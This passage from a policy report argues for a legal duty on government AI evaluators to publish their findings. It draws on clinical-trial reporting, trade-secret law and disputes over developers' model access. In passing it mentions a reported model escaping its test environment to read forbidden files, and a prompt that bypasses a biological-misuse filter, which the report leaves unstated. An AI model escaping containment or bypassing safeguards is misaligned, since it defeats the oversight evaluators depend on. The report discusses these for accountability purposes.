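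DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019 if it had enforced the law strictly. An FDA official had told them the year before that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance" and concentrated on the riskiest trials and on repeat offenders. In 2023 Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group founded by students, petitioned the FDA to send more notices, impose fines where appropriate and publish a list of pre-notices. The FDA agreed to the list but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

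The FDA may also have little to gain from enforcing this law. It already receives the results of the trials behind any drug a company wants to sell, so results missing from the public register harm doctors and researchers more than the agency's reviewers. When NIH breaks the rules, the FDA would have to act against another agency in its own department.

### The trials that the government excused

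The department also narrowed the law by interpretation. Its 2016 rule exempted sponsors from reporting a trial that ended before the rule took effect if the FDA had not approved the product by then. This exemption was large because companies usually test a drug before it is approved, as Ropes & Gray's *Federal District Court Holds Clinical Trial Sponsors Must Submit More Data* (2020) explained. The exemption covered about a decade of trials, including many trials of drugs that doctors now prescribe.

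Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, a doctor who runs the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, sued the department in December 2018. They asked the court to strike down the exemption and to order the government to issue a notice for every trial whose sponsor had failed to report.

In *Seife v. HHS*, decided in February 2020, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled for the plaintiffs on the first point. She held that the 2007 law "unambiguously requires" results from these trials once the FDA approves the product, and set the exemption aside. She ruled against them on the second point, leaving enforcement to the FDA's discretion, according to FDA Law Blog's *Court Determines That Decades Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published* (2020).

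The victory had little immediate effect. By late July, NIH had stated its new policy only in the frequently asked questions on the register's website (Ropes & Gray, *NIH Updates ClinicalTrials Guidance to Address Seife v. HHS*, 2020). In October, the main public tracker still didn't include the newly covered trials.

The judge in this case could overrule the department because Congress had said plainly which trials had to be reported. If an AI law let ministers decide which evaluations it covered, a court would have much less basis for overruling them. Even a clear statute could go unenforced unless it also took away the enforcer's discretion or gave someone else the right to act.

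### Trackers, letters and parliamentary pressure

The FDA doesn't publicly track compliance, so researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science do. Their site, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by name, ranks sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. It was still running in November 2026. Goldacre and his colleagues built a similar site for Europe.

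A tracker gives a university's managers a list of what they have missed, and journalists an easy story. But the evidence that trackers work by themselves is weak. The American tracker was already public in 2018, the year the on-time rate stopped rising.

British universities came under more direct pressure in January 2019, when the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to them about their unreported trials and warned that the committee could call them to give evidence. Their reporting on the European register improved a good deal over the next few years. The committee could name the worst offenders because the Oxford tracker had already ranked them, so the effect of the letters is hard to separate from that of the tracker.

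The improvement did not spread to registers that nobody was monitoring. In October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials on the American register that had been completed more than 13 months earlier and had no results there, about nine in ten of the total, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. American law covered only four of these, and neither British nor EU law required results for the rest. Many were a different kind of trial from those on the European register, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the World Health Organization had recommended reporting all of them within a year, and that recommendation alone had very little effect.

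On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not finished NIH's quality checks. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), took the messages as a sign of more active enforcement and advised sponsors to tighten their procedures. The FDA has not announced how many recipients then reported.

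Funders could apply more pressure than any letter, because most academic researchers need the next grant. The NIH audit suggests that this has disappointed so far because the people awarding the money didn't apply the condition in the law.

Since 28 April 2026, UK regulations have required sponsors of drug trials to register them and publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's end. These requirements were previously only guidance. The sponsor of a trial that ended on the day the rules began has until April 2027 to publish, so it is too early to know whether sponsors will comply.

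### Features of a duty that people obey

Compliance is best where the deadline runs from an obvious event. The FDA's approval of a drug is public, and companies posted most of the neuropsychiatric results within 30 days of it. On the European register, the deadline ran from a date that sponsors entered themselves, and they hadn't entered one for 29% of finished trials. A state evaluator could avoid a deadline in the same way by never declaring an evaluation finished. It would be safer to count from the model's public release, because the evaluator doesn't control it and everyone can see it. Models that are never released to the public would need a separate deadline, perhaps counted from the start of testing.

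To check compliance, outsiders also need a list of what is due for publication. These studies all relied on public registers. The American register keeps one field secret for commercial reasons, and for some trials that field decides whether the law applies, so DeVito and colleagues had to leave those trials out. Nobody could do such a study of AISI or CAISI, because neither publishes a list of its evaluations.

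Who enforces a publication law seems to matter as much as what powers they have. The FDA and NIH both had legal means to make sponsors report clinical trial results but rarely used them. Neither suffered much when results went unreported, and NIH itself had failed to report some. A ministry that oversees a state evaluator would be in a similar position, particularly if it had asked the evaluator to delay publication.

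The benefit of penalties is less certain. DeVito and colleagues argued that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines. That is plausible but untested, because the FDA has never fined anyone under this law. Some large drug companies reported nearly all their European trials without being fined, and the two American nudge units wrote up every one of their trials without any threat from a regulator. These organisations all had a routine for reporting. A fine on a state evaluator would only move public money around, so the penalty would have to be something its managers or ministers would personally notice, such as having to explain a missing report to the legislature by a fixed date.

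## What a trade-secret exception should cover

An evaluator could meet every deadline in a publication law and still tell readers very little by blacking out the important parts of its reports. The reason developers are most likely to give for such redactions is trade secrecy, but a government's own finding about a model is rarely the developer's trade secret. The secrets are mostly things testers see during an evaluation, such as the model's weights, hidden instructions and safeguard design. A law can protect those and still require evaluators to publish their findings.

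### Whose secret a test result is

The weights of a closed model clearly fit the legal definition of a trade secret. Developers guard them closely, and their secrecy is valuable because a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. Unpublished training methods and filter designs can qualify for the same reasons.

A test result seldom helps competitors build a better model. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model completes a simulated attack in four of ten attempts. The developer may badly want to hide this, but a competitor could not use it to improve its own model. The Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data. If published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the Court wrote, the company loses money because customers value the product less. The company has not lost an advantage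 over its competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret.

American courts have used two definitions of a trade secret. The broader one, from a 1939 legal treatise, covers any information a business uses that gives it an advantage over competitors without that information. For requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal appeals court in Washington uses a narrower one, which covers only secret plans, formulas, processes and devices for making a product. In a 2001 case described in the Department of Justice's guide to the act, the court held that the features and performance of airbags were not trade secrets, because they concerned the finished product and not how the company made it. Most AI evaluations also measure how a finished model performs.

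Two kinds of finding are harder to classify. American law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work, because it saves a rival the work of finding out. A report that explained why a confidential filter design had failed might therefore reveal a secret, though the failure rate alone would not. Measurements can also reveal details of a design. If a report included a model's speed on known hardware, an engineer might be able to estimate the model's size.

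### What American agencies may withhold

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, unless the law authorises it, so CAISI's staff have good reason to be careful with developers' material. A legal duty to publish would authorise them to disclose whatever it required them to publish.

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records. Its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which can be a company. The exemption generally does not cover information that the government produces itself.

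In the case closest to an AI evaluation, the consumer group Consumers Union sought the results of hearing aid tests that the Veterans Administration had run. The court found in 1969 that Exemption 4 didn't cover the results, because government staff had done the testing with their own expertise and equipment, and only the hearing aids had come from outside. A state evaluator that borrows a model and runs its own tasks on it is in much the same position.

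Other courts have been more generous to companies. In 2004 one treated government inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and sugar content of a firm's raisins as information obtained from the firm. A 2021 decision, upheld in 2023, let the aviation regulator withhold some of its own comments because readers might have deduced an aircraft maker's information from them. Another court protected government research that had "piggybacked" on a company's data. A developer could use these cases to argue that its notes and special access had shaped the evaluator's findings. Congress could prevent most such arguments by stating in the law that the evaluator's measurements are not the developer's information, except where they would reveal a secret about the model's design.

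A developer might also claim that its participation in testing is confidential. A court accepted a similar claim in 2015 from companies in a government security programme. But in 2023 an appeals court held that an agency had not explained in enough detail why contractors' names were commercial information. The claim would be weak for developers that have already announced their agreements with CAISI.

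In 2019, the Supreme Court made it much easier to justify keeping material secret when it does come from a company. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each of about 321,000 shops received in food stamps. For decades, courts had asked whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the justices dropped that test. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the ruling as holding that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government received it "under an assurance of privacy".

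Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that the act "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". His objection applies well to AI testing, because the evaluator and the developer may both prefer not to publish. However, the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) noted that broader protection might make companies more willing to share information.

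A 2016 amendment to the act in effect keeps part of the harm requirement for newer requests. Agencies may withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. The amendment didn't apply to the newspaper's request, which was older. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York applied the amendment to Exemption 4 in a case brought by Charles Seife, the journalism professor who had also sued over missing trial results.

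An agency can influence in advance whether a company's information counts as confidential. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information that a company keeps private is confidential if the agency expressly promises to keep it secret. If the agency instead gives notice that it will publish the information, the company loses that protection when it submits the information.

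### What the access agreement promises

Breaking a promise of secrecy can also cost the government money. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to disclose such data, and Monsanto sued.

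The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Whether publishing them amounted to a taking depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted them:

- Before October 1972, pesticide law didn't mention disclosure of these data. Publishing them was not a taking, because the Trade Secrets Act threatened officials with punishment but promised companies nothing.
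- From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law forbade the EPA to disclose them. Publishing these data could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law warned companies that the EPA could disclose the data. Publishing them was not a taking.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period because she thought a criminal ban on disclosure gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the later promise did.

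Depending on how its access agreement is worded, an AI developer could be in the position Monsanto was in during the 1970s promise or after the 1978 warning. A developer can claim that it relied on an agreement that promised to keep everything secret, but it has little ground to object to publication if the agreement said the evaluator would publish its findings. The nondisclosure terms that agencies offer under the June 2026 executive order could amount to a promise of secrecy if officials drafted them too broadly.

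A new law would therefore be safest for models that developers lend after it takes effect. Publishing CAISI's older evaluations would be riskier, because the government may have promised secrecy in the agreements behind them. Even then, the government would owe compensation only for trade secrets, not for customers who left after reading a bad result. The justices also held that Monsanto could not stop the EPA from disclosing the company's data, because the company could sue for compensation afterwards.

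The comparison is inexact because Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in return for the data, while American AI developers need no such permission to sell their models. Lending a model is therefore, if anything, more voluntary than handing over data was for Monsanto. A law that made testing compulsory would weaken this argument.

Developers fighting a compulsory publication law would probably cite the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this "could reduce risks to public health", and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The court blocked the law, finding that disclosure would expose the companies'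 trade secrets and upset their reasonable expectations, probably at severe economic cost, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002).

But the tobacco lists were close to recipes. The companies had tried and failed to copy one another's brands by chemical analysis, and an ordered list of ingredients would have made copying much easier. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a list of a model's training data and methods, not a report on what the model does. The case is also a weak precedent because the three judges split three ways (Holland & Knight, 2004). Texas collected similar lists but kept trade secrets private, and the companies never challenged its law.

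A more recent decision favours disclosure. Oregon law requires drug companies to explain large price increases, and lets the state publish even trade secrets when the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that the law was a taking on its face. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the free-speech claim but agreed with the majority on the takings claim. He reasoned that companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. The trade group PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that under this reasoning drug makers could never bring a takings claim. The petition was still pending in September, according to Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

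The free-speech part of the Oregon case matters less here, because a publication duty requires the government, not the developer, to speak. It could matter if a law also required developers to respond publicly to serious findings. The Ninth Circuit judged Oregon's demand for facts about particular products less strictly than two California laws that had made companies give opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring a developer to say what it had changed would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring it to say whether its model was dangerous to society.

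AI companies have started to make the property argument. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a court refused to suspend the law and found the takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI had argued that the law took its secrets outright, so the court did not need to weigh the company's expectations against the public's interest. Nobody seems ever to have won such a claim over trade secrets, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. A developer that wanted to block the publication of an evaluation would probably have to identify the passage that revealed a secret and explain how.

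### European and British rules

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It names trade secrets, confidential business information, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. Unlike the American exemption, it isn't limited to information that came from a company, so a developer could argue that it covers a test score the AI Office "obtained" through its own work. That reading is probably too broad, because the article protects particular interests, such as trade secrets, and a score seldom reveals a trade secret. But the wording is unclear enough that a cautious official could withhold the score.

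The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, publishes far more, even though drug companies write the trial reports. A rival asked the agency for a report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency agreed to release it after removing some passages, including details that might identify patients and some technical information about methods. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential.

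In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a drug trial report over the company's objection, although the court's own adviser had recommended the opposite. The court held that EU bodies may sometimes presume that a whole class of documents is confidential, but don't have to. A company that objects must identify the passages it wants withheld and show how releasing each would cause it harm that is reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. The same EU rules on access to documents cover the AI Office, but the Commission can refuse access to protect an investigation, so an evaluation would be harder to get than a drug trial report.

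British law has two relevant exemptions, both in the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which applies to AISI because it is part of a government department. Section 41 covers information supplied by someone who could sue for breach of confidence if it were released. The exemption is absolute, meaning the Act does not require a separate public interest test, but a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether the supplier could sue. A developer's notes on its safeguards could qualify, but AISI's own scores would not, because AISI produced them itself.

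Section 43 covers trade secrets and any information whose release is likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Publishing an unfavourable evaluation could easily do that, so the exemption is much wider than trade secrecy. However, the authority must also apply a public-interest test and disclose the information unless the reasons for secrecy outweigh those for disclosure. Ministers told Parliament that details of AISI's work were commercially sensitive. That could bring the details under section 43, but it could not by itself justify withholding them.

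Under the reasoning in the American Monsanto case, sales lost because customers learned of a fault don't count as the loss of a trade secret. Under Britain's section 43, such losses can count as commercial harm, which officials must weigh against the public's need to know. A publication law should follow the American approach here, because the most serious findings tend to do the most commercial harm.

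### How narrow exceptions grow

Section 6(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 is meant to protect companies from inaccurate or unfair publicity. Another part of section 6 covers trade secrets. Before the Consumer Product Safety Commission releases information that identifies a manufacturer, it normally has to give the company at least 15 days to comment. The commission must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. If the company still objects, it can sue to stop publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that these rules also apply when someone requests the commission's records.

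Together, these requirements encourage the commission to stay quiet or negotiate with manufacturers, even though each sounds reasonable on its own. In April 2019 *Consumer Reports* linked Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play baby sleeper to at least 32 infant deaths. It found the pattern because the commission had accidentally sent it data that identified manufacturers. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers within days. A developer's right to comment on a draft evaluation could have the same effect if the law also required the evaluator to prove that its report was "fair" before releasing it.

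Under US chemicals law, companies routinely claimed secrecy when they didn't have to justify it up front. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let them mark information as confidential when they told the EPA about a new chemical. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that about 95% of these notices contained something marked confidential. The EPA could challenge a claim, but doing so took staff time, and it challenged very few. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most claims when they made them, told the EPA to review many of them, and made most protection expire after ten years unless the company justified it again.

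California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish documents about how they manage serious risks. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. With the description, readers can at least see that something is missing. But the law doesn't require anyone independent to check a redaction before publication, and a developer can remove part of the explanation for the same reasons it removed the text.

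SB 53 applies to documents that developers write about themselves, so it makes sense to give them some discretion over what to redact. Letting a developer redact a government's findings on the same terms would be much harder to justify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so legislators may be tempted to copy the redaction clause anyway.

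### A mock evaluation report

Suppose a developer lends a state evaluator a closed model two months before release, along with a description of its misuse filter and a list of 12 known weaknesses. The access agreement protects material the developer supplies, but states that the evaluator will publish its own findings. The law requires a report on the day of release.

| Item in the report | Decision | Ground |
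|---|---|---|
| 1. The model's name, its version and the test dates | Delay until release, then publish | An unannounced product is a commercial secret until its launch |
| 2. It completed a simulated network attack in four of ten attempts | Publish | The evaluator's own measurement |
| 3. It refused fewer dangerous requests than two competing models | Publish | Lost sales don't make a finding a trade secret |
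| 4. How long the testers had, and which safeguards were off | Publish | Readers need this to interpret the results, and it reveals no design |
| 5. A prompt that gets past the biological-misuse filter | Publish the fact that a bypass exists; describe it after a repair or 90 days, whichever comes first; withhold the prompt | Security, not trade secrecy |
| 6. The developer's description of how the filter works | Redact | Supplied in confidence, and useful to a competitor building a filter |
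| 7. The developer's list of 12 known weaknesses, three of which the testers reproduced | Redact the list; publish the three results | The list is the developer's; the test results are the evaluator's |
| 8. Processing speeds on the developer's hardware, from which a rival could estimate the model's size | Redact the exact figures; publish a broad range | The measurement would reveal a design secret |

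Item 7 is the hardest. The developer could argue that the testers found the three weaknesses only because it told them where to look, and the "piggybacking" case would support that argument. But if the evaluator withheld every finding that began with a tip, a developer could keep any weakness out of the report by disclosing it first. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing the three results without the developer's explanation of their causes. It should also state that the developer volunteered the list, so that readers don't penalise the developer for being open.

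Redacting the speeds in item 8 is justified only because the testers had access to hardware that customers never see. If any customer could measure the same speeds after release, they would no longer be secret, and the evaluator should publish them.

A different access agreement could change most of these decisions. If a government accepted OpenAI's terms for private assessors, which make everything they learn from an unreleased model confidential, the developer could object to all eight items. Exemption 4 would probably still not cover items 2 and 3, because the evaluator produced them, but publishing them could break the contract. Lawmakers could prevent this by forbidding evaluators to sign agreements that restrict publication of their own findings.

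### Proof, review and expiry

The developer should bear the burden of proof, because it knows which details a competitor could use. After receiving a draft, it could have ten working days to mark specific passages and explain how a competitor would benefit from each. The evaluator would publish anything left unmarked. This is close to the European court's approach in the PTC case. American chemicals law has also required companies to justify secrecy claims upfront since 2016. Under Exemption 4, by contrast, the agency has to defend in court its decision to withhold a record, even if only the company knows why the record matters.

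Under a strict deadline, a developer might overlook a real secret in a long draft, and nobody can make it secret again after publication. The law could reduce this risk by protecting a short list of things even if the developer doesn't claim them: weights, source code, unreleased training methods and documents supplied in confidence.

Deciding who should review disputed claims is harder. The evaluator's staff understand the technology, but they need the developer's goodwill. Ministers may have their own reasons to keep a finding quiet. Judges are independent but slow, and a model may be obsolete before they decide. Massachusetts's tobacco rules let a company suspend disclosure simply by filing a lawsuit. A developer with the same right could file a weak case and keep a report secret through the months when most customers were deciding whether to buy.

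An independent reviewer with technical staff and security clearance could decide most disputes within two or three weeks. Britain's Information Commissioner already reviews refusals to release government records, though it would need more expertise and much shorter deadlines. The evaluator should publish the undisputed parts on time while the reviewer considers the rest. Developers could still go to court afterwards, but a judge should extend the delay only after finding that they have a good case.

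Redactions should also expire. A model's name needs protection only until release, and a filter's design needs it only while competitors could still learn from it. Two years after release would be a reasonable limit for most design details, with an extension if the developer showed that it still used them. Weights would need protection for as long as they stayed secret, but there is no reason to include them in an evaluation report.

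The law would also have to say what happens when a real trade secret hides a serious danger. The pesticide law in the Monsanto case makes the methods and results of safety tests available to the public but keeps manufacturing processes secret, unless the head of the EPA decides that disclosing them is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. An AI law could give the independent reviewer a similar power, to be used, for instance, when customers could not protect themselves from a faulty safeguard without knowing how it worked. Developers would know about the power before they lent a model, so in the United States it would be hard for them to claim later that the government had broken a promise.

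## Whether developers would stop handing over their models

A developer that dislikes a publication duty can avoid it in Britain and the United States by declining to lend its next model. Neither companies nor officials gave fear of publication as the reason for the refusals and delays that have become public since 2023. But no British or American evaluator has worked under such a duty, so nobody knows how developers would react to one. One can still calculate how many would have to refuse before the duty did more harm than good.

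### The cost of refusals

Suppose developers are about to release 100 models. If publication requires their consent, they lend the state evaluator 90 models and let it publish results for 30% of them, so the public learns about 27. If the evaluator must publish all its results and developers respond by lending only 60 models, the public learns about 60 instead of 27, but the government learns about 60 instead of 90.

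Under a duty to publish, the public would be better informed as long as developers withdrew fewer than 63 of the 90 models (70%) and so still lent more than 27. The government would know less if they withdrew even one.

The figures of 90% and 30% are only illustrations, and evaluators seem to publish less than 30% of their results. If they publish one in eight, as CAISI may have done up to May 2026, the public learns about roughly 11 models in 100 under the consent rule, and a duty to publish would do better if developers lent more than 11. Carve-outs would raise the threshold. If they made each compulsory report a fifth less useful than a voluntary one, developers would have to lend about 34 models in 100 to match the 27 under the original figures.

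To compare the rules, let G be the value of an evaluation to the government and the developer, and P the extra value of publishing it. The consent rule produces a total value of 90G + 27P. If developers lend n models under a duty to publish, that rule produces n(G + P), so it is better when n is greater than (90G + 27P) / (G + P).

| Extra value of publishing a result, compared with knowing it privately | Models developers must still lend, out of 100, for the two rules to be equal |
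|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| A third as much | 74 |
| The same | 59 |
| Three times as much | 43 |
| Only publication has any value | 27 |

The rows near the top suit someone who thinks evaluations help mainly through quick private repairs, like OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent, and those near the bottom suit someone who thinks they help mainly by informing customers and insurers. If the two benefits are equal, a duty to publish is still better even if developers withdraw about a third of the models they now lend.

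The calculation gives every model equal weight, but developers that expect bad results have the most reason to refuse. Suppose 20 of the 90 models have a serious weakness, and developers respond to the duty by withholding 30 models, including 15 of those 20. The evaluator then publishes all 60 of its results, and readers see serious weaknesses in 8% of models, compared with 22% of the original 90. The evaluator could reduce this distortion by publishing a list of the developers that refused, so that readers could treat a refusal as a warning. British MPs asked for something close to this in 2024.

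A developer could also keep lending models but give testers less to work with. Suppose testers find ten faults per model when they have the company's notes and a version without safeguards, but only four when they have just the public version. Under the consent rule, they find 900 faults in 90 models and publish 270. If the duty to publish leads every developer to lend only the public version, they find 360 faults in the same 90 models and publish them all. The public learns of 90 more faults, but testers privately warn developers of 540 fewer.

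Each company decides whether to hand over its models, and only a few companies build the most capable ones. The share of those models handed over would therefore probably fall in large steps. If one leading developer withdrew, the average share across all developers might hardly change, even though the government had lost early access to the model it most needed to test.

If a developer refuses to lend a model, the evaluator can usually still test it, though only once it is on sale and in less depth. The calculation assumes that the evaluator would learn nothing, so it is too pessimistic in this respect.

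### Why developers have shared or refused

There is no official list of refusals, and the British government cited commercial sensitivity when MPs asked for one. The available information comes from journalists and the companies.

AISI had trouble getting models early on. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given it access before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. In August 2025, TIME reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it. Clegg objected to duplicated work. A duty to publish would add a little to that work, since companies would have to check drafts, but wouldn't require another set of tests.

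Developers also worry about security. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of giving outside evaluators access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the test should end. Publication of the findings isn't on the list, but this is only weak evidence that companies don't mind it, because the study was about security and covered private evaluators, not governments. Still, the study suggests that a state evaluator with good security could remove one important reason for refusing access.

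Companies have reasons to cooperate too. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI in May 2026, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies could not test for national security risks on their own. NIST expected the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models, so a company might have volunteered hoping to avoid something stricter.

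None of these benefits depends on keeping the results secret. Microsoft would still get help from government experts if the government later published the experts' findings. However, the full terms of the agreements aren't public, so the companies may have received promises of confidentiality that they considered essential.

Developers' behaviour after earlier publications is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes deeper access in the year after the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Anthropic also let UK AISI test Mythos 5 after the institute published its results on Mythos Preview. Those reports described strong abilities, which a company may not mind advertising, so developers' behaviour after AISI published something more embarrassing is a better test.

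### The dispute of September 2026

On 4 August 2026, AISI published its report on Mythos 5's attack on a real open-source project. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

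Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, although the timing could suggest that it was punishing AISI for its report. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had granted access to American bodies similar to AISI. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only one reviewing the most advanced models.

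Later that month, Politico reported that the White House was responsible for at least part of this, because its Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

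Politico's story appeared on 24 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These were the models at issue, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI could therefore no longer test them before release, but it could still test what the companies sold to the public. Its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September.

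On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed its request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, gives no reason for the reversal. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was by then preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

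Anthropic then resumed sharing. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published its follow-up on the Mythos 5 incident, again naming the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI had tested a pre-release version, and the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system card for the model has a section on those tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, again drew on the institute's pre-deployment testing.

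This makes retaliation an unlikely explanation for the missed test. Anthropic knew about the August report when it lent Mythos 5.2, though it may have lent the model before the October investigation came out. The White House request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic was still working with other outside testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes findings from METR, which publishes its own reports, and from an unnamed partner that saw the model escape its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The card also raises Anthropic's estimate of the model's alignment risk from very low to low, partly because of recent disclosures about incidents in cyber evaluations.

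The episode is still only weak evidence about how developers would react to a publication duty. A company that objected to publication might give a more respectable reason, and AISI could choose what to publish and when. A legal duty would remove that choice, so developers could not negotiate over a particular report.

In this dispute, AISI lost access because of the developers' own government, a risk that the usual objection leaves out. A British publication duty could give that government a new reason to object. If American officials want time to secure their systems before sharing a model with Britain, they will be less willing to share it with an institute that must publish its findings on the day of release. A British law could reduce this risk by allowing a short delay for security reasons. An American law would not have this problem, because CAISI tests models from American companies.

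### Testing models already on sale

Crash-test programmes avoid the problem of access by buying cars. The American government has published crash-test results for consumers since the late 1970s. Euro NCAP, a European programme that the British transport department helped to set up, published its first results in 1997. Carmakers complained that its standards were so strict that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so a few months later.

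A state evaluator can do the same with any AI model on general sale, which weakens developers' threat to stop lending their models. A developer that refuses to lend its model before release will still face a report after release, and will have lost the private warning and the time to fix faults that came with cooperating. If the duty to publish covered purchased models as well as borrowed ones, refusing would more often delay bad news than prevent it.

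But a car buyer gets the whole car, and engineers can take it apart. An evaluator that buys access to a closed AI model can only send it prompts and read its answers, which Hurel and colleagues call black-box access. Grey-box access includes some information about the model's internal workings, while white-box access includes the weights, the design and the training data. The developer of a closed model can also see the test questions, change the model without changing its name, or ban an account that keeps making dangerous requests.

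A government can check a model's safeguards well by testing it as a customer, but it can't measure the model's dangerous abilities well that way. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cyber security. Although AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1, it could have bought access to Fable 5.1 and tested that. It would have learned how well the safeguards worked, but much less about what the model could do without them.

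Models with downloadable weights are the exception, because an evaluator needs almost nothing from the developer to test them. It can run them on its own computers, remove their safeguards and keep its questions private. If the developer refused access before release, the evaluator would mainly lose time, but that delay is serious because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

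Buying also requires the model to be on sale in the evaluator's country. Mythos 5.1 initially wasn't available in Britain. In June 2026, the American government temporarily blocked foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A British crash-test programme for AI would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but AISI would still depend on the American government to allow foreign access.

### Compelling access under Article 92

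Article 92 of the AI Act lets the EU AI Office evaluate a model without the developer's permission. The office can do this to check compliance only if the documents it has requested are not enough. It can investigate serious risks only in the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

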